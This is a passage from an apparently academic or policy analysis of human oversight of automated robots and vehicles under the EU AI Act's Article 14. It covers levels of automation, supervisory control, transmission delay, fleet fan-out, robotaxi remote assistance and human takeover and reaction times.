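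De Winter and his co-authors disagree about whether shared or traded control is better for cars. One argues that guiding forces on the steering wheel keep drivers involved and let them catch the automation's errors, while another argues that traded control is more promising for road safety. They agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. A warehouse aisle could be simple or moderately complex, depending on how many people are in it. The ten levels don't help with this choice because they describe who selects, approves and carries out an action, and two parties who steer together do all three at once.

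### Does a level fix the ability to intervene?

Here, the ability to intervene means that the overseer can, under stated conditions, change or stop the robot's action in time to prevent a stated harm. Level 6 seems the most likely to guarantee this, since it expressly gives the person a chance to object.

Suppose a picker has radioed the control room that he is working on a ladder in aisle 7. The robot's usual aisle is blocked, so its software plans a route through aisle 7, shows it on the console and waits for a veto. If the veto window is 20 seconds, the overseer has time to read the message, remember the ladder and reject the route. If it is 0.2 seconds, the robot sets off before she has read the message. She can still stop the robot if it has a stop button, but she could do that at level 7 too. The robot is at level 6 in both cases, because that level requires a veto window but doesn't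 set its length.

The 1978 wording partly avoids this problem. At level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", so one could argue that the robot with the 0.2-second window doesn't qualify. In the 2000 paper, the computer instead allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", and a window of any length satisfies that. Even the older wording gives no number, so an assessor would have to find out how much time is plenty for this overseer and this hazard. Once she knew that, she could judge whether the window is long enough without using the level.

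Later scales still do not specify how long the operator has to veto. Level 5 of the eight-level naval framework by van Tuijn and colleagues gives the operator a "context-dependent time to veto". That is reasonable for a general framework, since no single time would suit both a boat and a robot arm, but someone still has to set the time for each product.

The level also depends on what counts as one decision. The overseer might approve each job, such as fetching a particular crate, which puts the robot at level 5. But the policy sends tens of movement commands a second during that job, and she can't approve or veto them one by one, so the robot is at level 7 or higher for its movements. Her approval of the job protects the picker only from hazards she could foresee when she gave it.

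Two robots can also have the same level of automation for the same decision but differ in whether anyone could stop them. Suppose both robots choose their own movements at level 7, and a picker is standing in the aisle ahead. In both cases, the overseer takes one second to decide and press stop. The figures are invented.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the picker comes into view | 4 m | 3 m |
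| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Video and command delay combined | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| Braking distance | 0.1 m | 1 m |
| Total distance before the robot stands still | 0.7 m | 5 m |

Robot A stops more than three metres short of the picker. Robot B reaches him after 1.5 seconds, half a second before the stop command takes effect. If the warehouse company capped robot B's speed at 0.5 metres per second, the same overseer on the same slow network could stop it in little more than a metre. The cap would prevent the injury without changing the robot's level of automation.

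The level of automation determines what the robot does if the overseer doesn't respond, for example because she is distracted or the network has failed. A level 5 robot stays where it is until someone approves the route, whereas a level 6 robot drives off unless someone objects. An assessor can check this in a minute by unplugging the network cable and watching what the robot does.

A new scheme can blur even this distinction. Van Tuijn and colleagues propose a mode for safety-critical actions called "human-approved execution", in which the system acts after explicit approval or after a visible veto interval runs out. This mode covers both level 5 and level 6 on the 1978 scale. A naval officer who saw "human-approved" on the screen might reasonably assume that a broken link would prevent the action, when the system could act once the timer ran out.

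### The dispute over levels as a theory

Human-factors researchers have also used the levels to predict how people will perform. If a given level reliably produced a certain workload or quality of response, an assessor could infer something about the overseer from the level alone. David Kaber's *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018) questions how well such predictions work. The account of his position below comes mostly from his critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

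According to them, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results, and that models of how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do. He still wants to keep the levels, partly because they are "handy" and partly because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He proposes developing finer-grained models and testing them against better data.

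Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help, since researchers have been working on the problem for more than 65 years. They suspect the concept itself is faulty. They also reject the argument that designers should keep the levels until something better comes along, because they think this argument hinders the search for alternatives.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence concerns who took part in the experiments. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects people's performance, and it supports predicting performance from the level of automation. However, only four of those experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of the four the military participants were working outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these four along with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear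 operators in a full-scale simulator. Most of the correlations between level and performance, workload or awareness of the situation were zero.

This is a good reason not to apply the student results to a control room, but it doesn't show that levels have no effect on professionals. The comparison covers five experiments with many empty cells, and a zero means only that the experiment found no statistically significant ordering. Their own experiment found a large effect on operators' awareness of the situation, but none on routine performance or workload.

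Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who gave up on the levels. Several airlines had policies that ranked cockpit automation in a rigid hierarchy, but they dropped the ranking after using it for a while because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone working on automated drilling found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than the workshop anecdote because it came from daily use.

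The airlines' problem can easily arise in the warehouse too. The overseer might switch off automatic route planning but leave automatic grasping on, or do the reverse, and neither setting is clearly the higher level. Rating each function separately, as the four-stage model allows, avoids ranking one setting above the other without good reason. Jamieson and Skraaning object that with enough separate ratings, researchers end up describing individual systems instead of making general predictions. This is a serious problem for a theory, but it hardly matters to an assessor evaluating a single robot.

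Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to the idea of dividing work between people and machines. Their *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) takes its title from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists assume that a designer can assign each part of a job to one or the other without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work that remains and creates new work. When the policy takes over grasping, the overseer has the new task of judging from video whether an unfamiliar movement is a harmless correction or the start of an accident. The pickers may also change their habits, for example by walking closer to the arm once they trust it. A level of automation shows that the computer now does the grasping, but it doesn't show these other changes.

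Defenders can reply that the levels were never meant as a theory. Shneiderman (2020) quotes Sheridan's own later remark that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". On this view, the levels are a vocabulary for discussing designs, so it is somewhat unfair to fault them for poor predictions. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, calling levels "very valuable from an engineering perspective" but not clear enough for users without other concepts, such as the modes a machine can be in and the transitions between them. Users deal with modes directly, and too many modes can leave them unsure what the machine is doing.

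The defence works for the original list, but not for later research that did use levels to predict performance. It also doesn't address Shneiderman's criticism that, on a single scale, human control falls as automation rises. He proposes treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that designers can aim for high levels of both. The warehouse robot could have both if it braked automatically and the overseer could lower its speed limit at any time.

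For an assessor, the most useful later addition is in the driving levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which assign responsibility for the fallback, meaning what happens when the automation fails or reaches its limits. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the system must be able to bring the car to a low-risk condition without help. An assessor could likewise check whether the warehouse robot depends on the overseer when its policy can't handle a crate, or puts the crate down and stops by itself.

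Even so, the definition of level 3 does not specify how many seconds the person has to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that the SAE scheme excludes automatic emergency braking. A warehouse scale built the same way would leave out the scanner, which probably does the most to keep the robot from hitting people.

### What "level of autonomy" means in Article 14(3)

The AI Act comes closest to defining "level of autonomy" in Recital 12, which describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention.

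These are two different properties. Flemisch and colleagues make much the same distinction when they define levels of automation as a division of work, which is related to but different from how far a machine can operate without human intervention. A robot might be able to work unaided for a whole shift, but its owner may have set it to ask for approval before each job. It would then have a low level of automation for those jobs despite its high capability. The ten levels therefore cover at most one of the two properties the recital describes.

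Researchers have started to connect the levels with the Act, though not yet through this clause. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) warn that people find it harder to stay involved and intervene as levels of automation and system complexity rise. Drawing on earlier work, they recommend choosing suitable levels for acquiring information, making decisions and carrying out actions. When they summarise Article 14, they mention the risks and the context of use but not the level of autonomy, so they don't say which scale the clause might refer to.

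Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate" with the risks and context as well as the level of autonomy. An assessor can therefore treat the scanner's autonomy as a reason to demand less of the overseer, because the scanner protects the picker by acting independently of the overseer. If autonomy were the only criterion, more autonomy would seem to call for more oversight, which is sensible for the learned policy but odd for the scanner. Applied to the whole robot, that criterion might even seem to penalise a manufacturer for adding automatic braking.

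A function's level of automation helps an assessor decide which of the oversight abilities listed in Article 14(4) to examine most closely. At levels 2 to 5, where the robot only recommends routes or waits for approval, the overseer mainly has to understand the recommendation and avoid accepting it out of habit. At level 6, she has a limited time to veto the robot's action, so she also needs a message she can understand within that time. From level 7 upwards, she has to notice problems while the robot is already moving and be able to stop it.

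Some levels also rule out oversight. At the top of the naval scale, the human sets a mission and can then neither get status updates nor interact with the system. A high-risk robot that worked this way could hardly satisfy Article 14, however good its software. The lower levels leave room for oversight, but knowing that a robot operates at one of them isn't enough to establish that oversight would work, as the veto window and the two robots illustrate.

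A manufacturer that relies on a level in its documentation should therefore state which function the level applies to, what the robot does if nobody responds, and the shortest veto window it allows. The shortest window matters because the veto window may be only a software setting. A warehouse company could cut it from 20 seconds to 0.2, and the robot would still be at level 6.

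## Supervisory control of one robot or many

Levels of automation describe how a person and a machine divide a decision. Supervisory control theory describes how a person sets goals, watches the results and intervenes while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten levels, also did much to develop this theory.

### Two control loops

Supervisory control has two control loops, each of which uses the result of one action to correct the next. The computer runs the fast inner loop, which in the warehouse robot is the policy's loop, and the overseer runs the slow outer one. She gives the robot a job, checks its progress, and changes the goal or stops the robot, perhaps once every few minutes.

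Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report on a US National Research Council workshop, define supervisory control as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes what passes between the two sides. The person sends goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and the machine sends back reports of progress and difficulties, plus raw sensor data on request. The person need not be far away, and one control station can serve many robots. (The Machinery Regulation also uses the word "supervisor", with its own legal meaning, for the person who oversees autonomous mobile machinery.)

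In direct teleoperation, the overseer closes the inner loop herself. When she steers the gripper with a joystick and a video feed, every correction passes through her eyes, her hand and the network. In full autonomy, nobody closes an outer loop while the robot works.

The three differ in what happens when the overseer leaves her desk for ten minutes. A robot under direct teleoperation stops making progress. A robot under supervisory control continues its job, but nobody can correct it until she returns. A fully autonomous robot is unaffected because she had no part in its work.

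During a shift, the warehouse robot normally runs under supervisory control, but it switches to direct teleoperation whenever the overseer takes the joystick. An assessor has to examine both arrangements, because network delay affects them differently.

### The five roles and Article 14(4)

*Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2026), an online summary of Sheridan's work, lists his five supervisor roles in the order they occur: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The table matches these roles to the abilities in Article 14(4).

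| Role | Example in the warehouse | Matching ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Keeping the robot out of aisle 7 while a picker is on a ladder there | Understanding the system's capacities and limitations; deciding not to use it |
| Teaching | Entering the job and its limits in a form the software can carry out | None |
| Monitoring | Comparing the video and status reports with the plan | Detecting anomalies; interpreting the output; staying aware of automation bias |
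| Intervening | Stopping the robot, changing its route or taking the joystick | Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output; stopping the system |
| Learning | Noticing that the gripper slips on wet crates and changing the next plan | None |

The match is inexact in places. Awareness of automation bias affects how well the overseer monitors, but it isn't a task in itself. Interpreting the output could also belong to diagnosis, which in another version of the list is a separate step between monitoring and intervening.

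Article 14(4) has no counterpart to teaching because it starts from a finished system. In early supervisory control, the person watching the machine had often just told it what to do, so she knew what to expect. With a learned policy, the manufacturer does most of the teaching before the sale, and the overseer has to find out the robot's limits from the manual or from experience.

Learning is missing from Article 14(4) for a different reason. The Act's closest duties to learning, keeping logs and reporting risks, fall on the warehouse company. Article 14(4) does not require a console on which the overseer can record that the gripper slips on wet crates, so the next shift may have to discover the problem again.

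The roles also have very different time limits. Planning may take an hour, and learning can wait until the end of the week, but an intervention may have to work within a second. Neither Sheridan's list nor Article 14(4) includes these limits.

### Moving and waiting

Supervisory control theory grew out of the problem of delayed signals. Sheridan traces modern teleoperators to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the direct view, so the operator could be any distance away. But a signal relayed by satellite takes five to six seconds to travel from the earth to the moon and back, according to Black's *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970).

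Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how transmission delay affects a simple task. People used a basic manipulator, which moved in two directions and could grasp, to pick up a small block with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, later tested more complex tasks.

Most operators spontaneously adopted what Ferrell called a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, held still until the delayed picture showed where the arm had ended up, and then made the next movement. This made the completion time predictable from trials without any delay. Leaving out a small allowance for reaction time, the relationship is roughly:

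time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × delay)

Suppose that a grasp takes 6 seconds without delay, and that a delay makes the operator wait five times. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, the grasp takes about 6 + 5 × 3.2 = 22 seconds. More precise work needs more corrections, and each correction adds another wait.

Black, one of Sheridan's master's students, checked whether this held for a more realistic arm with six directions of movement. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video tape machine and playing it back on another further along the tape. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and half of the 360 trials had the delay.

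All three subjects moved and waited without being told to. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay consistently increased the share of time spent on final positioning, where precision matters most. Black also saw problems that a formula for completion time would not capture. The subjects' hands drifted as they tried to hold still for 3.5 seconds, and even breathing could spoil a careful alignment. Because they had no force feedback, they sometimes pressed the gripper hard against the table without knowing it.

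These experiments are good evidence that delay slows people down but provide little evidence about safety. In Black's study, a trial ended and was repeated later if the subject made a mistake that changed the basic task, so the completion times describe successful attempts. An assessor would also want to know how often the delay led to a mistake.

Moving and waiting also depends on the surroundings staying still while the operator waits for the picture, as a wooden block does but a walking picker does not.

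### Putting the fast loop on the robot

Supervisory control avoids much of this problem by moving the inner loop to the robot, where signals have almost no distance to travel. The operator sends a goal such as "grasp the block", and the robot makes the small corrections itself, so the delay affects each new instruction but not each correction.

Sheridan points out that this helps even without a transmission delay, because avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object sometimes requires a faster reaction than a distant person can manage. The warehouse robot's laser scanner works on the same principle.

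Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, a system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine carried out the well-defined subtasks under supervision. Learned policies change this division of labour. Manufacturers use them for subtasks that engineers found hard to define, such as grasping an odd-shaped crate, so the overseer can no longer assume that the machine's part of the job is predictable.

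*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews 30 years of other methods for reducing the effect of delay when a person does have to steer. One is the predictive display, which Verplank proposed for undersea vehicles. For a robot arm, it can be a stick figure that moves immediately on top of the delayed video. Another method is to let the robot switch to local control when it touches something, so that the arm gives way under force without waiting for a command. Continuously sending delayed contact forces back to the hand that is steering can make the whole system unstable, because the push arrives too late.

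Today's networks have much shorter delays than a link to the moon, but even short delays matter. In one simulation of space manipulation, people switched from continuous control to moving and waiting once the delay reached a quarter of a second. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, in which staff advise a vehicle without driving it.

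For the warehouse robot, an assessor should therefore test steering and stopping separately. Suppose the video and command delays add up to one second. If the overseer makes ten joystick corrections to free a stuck crate, waiting each time, the delay adds about ten seconds, which is annoying but usually harmless. If she presses stop, the delay adds only one second, but the robot may hit someone in that time. The total stopping time also includes noticing the hazard, deciding and braking, which the next section covers.

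### How many robots can one person oversee?

Once a robot can work by itself for a while, its overseer has time for another one. The number of similar robots that one person can handle is their fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the overseer needs to get it working properly again. Suppose a warehouse robot can work for five minutes without help and then needs 30 seconds of the overseer's time. During those five minutes, she can help ten other robots for 30 seconds each, so the formula gives a maximum of 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 robots.

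This plan works only if the robots need help strictly in turn. Helping eleven robots for 30 seconds each takes the operator five and a half minutes, which is exactly when the first one needs her again. She has no free time, and if two robots need help at once, one has to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people controlling several drones, added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

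They included the time a robot waits because the operator is working out what is going on, is helping another robot, or has not noticed that it needs help. If the robots in the example wait 30 seconds on average, the estimate falls from 11 to 300 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 6.

A queueing model shows how easily a wait of that length can arise. Suppose five robots together call for help at random, once a minute on average, and each call takes 30 seconds on average. The overseer could handle two calls a minute, so she is busy only half the time. In the simplest random queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the mean wait before she starts on a call is:

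share of time busy ÷ (calls she can handle per minute − calls per minute) = 0.5 ÷ (2 − 1) = 0.5 minutes

The mean wait is therefore 30 seconds even though she is idle half the time. She answers half of the calls immediately, but almost one in five waits more than a minute.

M/M/1 overestimates the wait for such a small fleet because it assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate while robots are waiting, but a waiting robot doesn't call again. If each robot works for an average of five minutes before calling, a version of the model that leaves waiting robots out of the call rate gives a mean wait of about 14 seconds for five robots and about 64 seconds for the 11 that the fan-out formula allows.

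Whether that is acceptable depends on what the call is about. A minute's wait reduces productivity somewhat when a robot has stopped in front of a blocked aisle, but even 14 seconds is far too long when its arm is swinging towards a picker, since Robot B in the earlier example reached the picker after 1.5 seconds.

The software should put urgent alarms at the front of the queue, but that only helps if something has detected the danger. If a robot's sensors have missed the picker, it will not call, so the overseer must notice him herself. With five robots, she spends half of each minute on calls. If she divided the other half equally among the video feeds, she would watch each robot for six seconds a minute. A later section covers how well people keep their attention on such feeds.

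The fan-out formula also has no term for harm. "Acceptable" work during the neglect time usually means the robot is making progress, so a robot that delivers crates for hours without help could qualify even if it drives too close to people. An assessor should ask how the manufacturer measured neglect time before relying on the result.

### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Companies that run robotaxis and driverless trucks already oversee large fleets remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. The AI Act does not cover these vehicles, which operate on American roads, but the companies face the same problem as a warehouse company with many robots and few overseers.

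Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 of its remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said its fleet had over 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty, though some will be parked or charging. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent is on duty.

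Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule. Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input, but the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. If every car were on the road and each call took ten seconds, the fan-out formula would allow 43 cars per agent as long as each car ran for seven minutes between calls. The same ratio would fit one call every seven hours.

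All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to the senator's office. Waymo says the raw number of requests isn't material to the system's performance, partly because the car resolves most of them before an agent answers. That may be a fair point about driving skill, but an assessor can't work out how long a request waits without knowing how often requests come in and how long they take to handle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate, accusing the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency".

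The companies disclosed more about delay and what remote staff are allowed to do. The table draws on their letters and on figures some of them later gave to the senator's office.

| Company | Delay on the link | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median one way: 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Answer questions and suggest paths; a reserve tool can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
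| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise, change the path or nudge the car; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Suggest or approve driving choices |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Approve plans, suggest paths or direct the vehicle to stop |
| Nuro | 200 ms one way | Give limited, structured input |
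| Aurora | Not disclosed | Give information or advice when a truck requests it |

Most of this is supervisory control with a narrow outer loop, in which the vehicle keeps control of steering and braking and a person helps it choose what to do next. Tesla also allows direct teleoperation, but its staff can take control only at or below 2 mph. Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training at the time of its letter.

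The senator's office worries about the delays because dangerous situations can develop in tenths of a second. It notes that Waymo's link from abroad is two-thirds slower than its domestic one. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter if the agents were driving, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time. But Waymo says the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the car travels almost 70 metres. An agent this slow could not prevent a collision over either link, and Waymo doesn't expect the agents to.

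### Answering a question and preventing a collision

The companies state this limit explicitly. Waymo wrote that its agents don't passively watch vehicles to spot when one needs intervention, and that the requests aren't designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. Zoox does monitor its fleet remotely, but wrote that its staff need not respond in real time to avoid a collision. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that a truck should remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

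A robot that requests help has already detected something unusual. It can slow down or stop until an answer comes, so a late answer mainly causes delay. To prevent a collision, however, the overseer may have to notice a hazard that the robot has missed while the robot keeps moving, and a late reaction can then result in injury.

A company's staff might therefore answer 99% of requests within ten seconds, but that would be almost no evidence that they could stop a vehicle that was about to hit someone. Similarly, if the warehouse overseer mostly helps robots past blocked aisles, her response times on those calls are not evidence that she could protect a picker.

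Answering questions can still be dangerous if the answer is wrong. According to the senator's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo and the other companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. The incident shows that the vehicle's own check can't be the only protection against a mistaken answer, though one incident doesn't show how often that check fails. The office also asks whether a slow link may have given the agent outdated information, but offers no evidence that it did.

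Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Article 26 of the AI Act sets no limit on shift length, so neither arrangement would breach it by itself.

A warehouse company that copied the robotaxi model would have staff who answer robots' requests but don't watch the robots continuously. This could work well for blocked aisles and awkward crates, but it would leave open who detects anomalies the robots miss and who presses the stop button, both of which Article 14(4) covers. The company could give those tasks to people on the warehouse floor, with emergency stops within reach, or to a second overseer who doesn't answer requests. If it relies on the laser scanner instead, the provider should document that the scanner, not the person at the desk, prevents collisions.

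## The time needed to intervene and stop safely

An overseer can prevent an accident only if she finishes intervening before it is too late. As a formula:

intervention time ≤ available time

Intervention time and available time both start at the first sign of a hazard that the overseer could perceive. Intervention time ends when the robot reaches a safe state, and available time ends at the last moment when reaching that state would still prevent harm. If the overseer is looking away when a warehouse picker steps into the aisle, the intervention time gets longer but the available time stays the same.

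Intervention time has six parts. It includes the time the overseer takes to perceive a sign of danger, understand it, decide to act and press the button. It also includes the time the network takes to carry the picture to her and her command back, and the time the robot takes to stop.

### A braking example

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a picker who is standing still. The overseer needs 2 seconds to react to the picture on her screen, the link adds 0.25 seconds each way, and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s². All of these values are assumptions. Between the first sign and standstill, the robot covers:

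speed × (overseer's time + link delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 1.5 × 2.5 + 1.5² ÷ 3 = 3.75 + 0.75 = 4.5 m

The robot hits the picker at about 1.2 m/s if he comes into view 4 metres ahead, but stops half a metre short of him if he comes into view 5 metres ahead.

The same comparison in seconds must account for the robot slowing down during the last second. The robot stops after 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 seconds. To avoid hitting a picker 5 metres away, it must start braking within (5 − 0.75) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds and stop one second later, so the available time is about 3.8 seconds. An assessor who simply divided 5 metres by the robot's full speed would get 3.3 seconds and wrongly conclude that it hits the picker. At 4 metres, the available time is about 3.2 seconds.

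The table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were. The original total is 4.5 metres.

| Value | Twice as good | Total distance | Twice as bad | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.75 m/s | 2.1 m | 3 m/s | 10.5 m |
| Overseer's time | 1 s | 3.0 m | 4 s | 7.5 m |
| Link delay each way | 0.125 s | 4.1 m | 0.5 s | 5.25 m |
| Deceleration | 3 m/s² | 4.1 m | 0.75 m/s² | 5.25 m |

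Speed has the largest effect on total stopping distance because the robot travels farther during each second of delay and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The overseer's response time has the next largest effect. A better network or better brakes would help much less here, although the network would matter more if its delay were several seconds.

Unlike the robot's speed, the overseer's reaction time can't be set by the manufacturer or anyone else. She would have to press stop within about 1.7 seconds to save the picker at 4 metres, and within 2.3 seconds at 5 metres. A small error in the assumed reaction time of 2 seconds could therefore change the outcome.

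### From seeing to pressing stop

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides a person's reaction into perceiving the movement, deciding whether to stop it, and moving a hand to the stop button. Perceiving, which in this model includes recognising the danger, typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. It takes longer if the arm is slow or hard to see against its background, or if the person is busy.

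For the hand movement, they use Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long people take to reach a target:

movement time = constant × log₂(distance to button ÷ size of button + 0.5)

The constant is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With a constant of 0.1, a hand 40 centimetres from a 5-centimetre button takes about 0.3 seconds to reach it, and a hand 10 centimetres away takes a little over 0.1 seconds. Moving the button closer is worthwhile but saves less than 0.2 seconds.

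The time needed to decide is harder to quantify. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, in which a person acts once the evidence of danger passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces needless stops but makes the overseer miss more real hazards. The best threshold depends on how common dangerous movements are and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A manager who complains about every late crate therefore pushes the overseer to raise her threshold, which makes her more likely to miss a hazard even with the same console and robot.

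A person who misses a hazard has no reaction time to measure. Helander and colleagues therefore calculate the risk of injury by adding two probabilities, that of responding too late and that of wrongly deciding not to respond. An assessor who averages reaction times only from the occasions when the overseer pressed stop would leave out the wrong decisions not to respond.

They also describe an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which people pressed a button that should have made a robot arm rise, but the arm moved towards them instead. On average, participants pressed stop after 0.53 seconds. Adding two standard deviations gives 1.42 seconds, and an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels about 20 centimetres in that time. Someone programming the arm might have their face 20 to 30 centimetres from it, so the experiment supported 14 cm/s as a speed limit. At the 25 cm/s that American and international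 standards allowed, the arm would have moved about 36 centimetres in the same time.

This is a sensible way to set a speed limit because it starts from a slow reaction instead of an average one. However, it leaves out the distance the arm travels while braking, which an assessor would have to add.

In a pilot experiment, nine men hit an emergency button whenever a robot arm overshot its target. They took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s. The faster movement was easier to notice, but the arm overshot by 10.9 cm, compared with 6 cm at the slower speed. The men had practised and knew exactly which movement to look for, while an overseer watching a robot run a learned policy usually doesn't know this in advance.

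### Takeover times in automated driving

Most of the data on how quickly people take over from a machine come from cars. Takeover time is the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In comparisons within studies, drivers holding a device took 1.3 seconds longer, and drivers who had already taken over once were about a second faster the next time. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster after an audible or vibrating request than after a purely visual one, though few studies tested this.

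Takeover times vary widely between individuals, which averages don't show. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people drove a simulated automated car while either monitoring it or reading a newspaper. The car asked them to take over from time to time in non-urgent situations. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The newspaper readers were slower and varied more.

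The driver who took 25.7 seconds could probably have taken over much faster in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can take over from how fast they feel they need to, and found that drivers use more time when they have more. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second before a collision added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. The time needed to intervene therefore depends partly on the time available. If a better sensor gave the overseer one more second, she might use a quarter of it and keep the rest as a margin.

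*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, concludes that earlier warnings help up to a point, but takeovers get worse again when the warning comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. The review suggests giving each driver a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This is more sensible than one fixed time for everybody, but the review presents it as a framework and doesn't say how large the buffer should be.

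### Why the mean is the wrong figure

Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Suppose the warehouse overseer reacts to nine hazards in 1.5 seconds each and to a tenth in 6.5 seconds. Her mean is 2 seconds, the value used in the braking example. If she always took the mean time, the robot would always stop before reaching a picker 5 metres ahead, but on the tenth occasion it actually needs more than 11 metres. The same calculation for a picker 4 metres ahead has the robot hitting him every time, although it would actually stop in time on nine occasions out of ten.

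Zhang and colleagues warn that outliers, not the mean, determine the risk of collision, and that their analysis can't be used to decide how much time is safe. But they found that conditions with a higher mean also had a larger standard deviation, so the mean gives some indication of how slow the slowest people are. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took on average 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. Two standard deviations above those means would be 4.5 and 5.9 seconds.

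The published mean takeover times are also somewhat too low, because the researchers left out drivers in collision scenarios who never reacted and so had no takeover time to record. For safety, these failures to react are the most important result of the experiment.

A better figure for an assessor is a high percentile, such as the time within which 99 out of 100 overseers respond, counting every missed hazard as a failure. Small experiments can't provide this figure. Eriksson and Stanton's study of 26 drivers shows that response times vary widely, but the sample is too small to estimate how long the slowest one in a hundred would take.

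### Noticing a hazard without an alert

In most takeover experiments, timing starts when the car alerts the driver, so the measured time excludes the time a driver would need to notice the hazard unaided. If the warehouse robot raises an alarm, the time its software takes to detect the danger adds to the overseer's reaction time. Without an alarm, she has to be looking at the right screen and recognise the danger herself.

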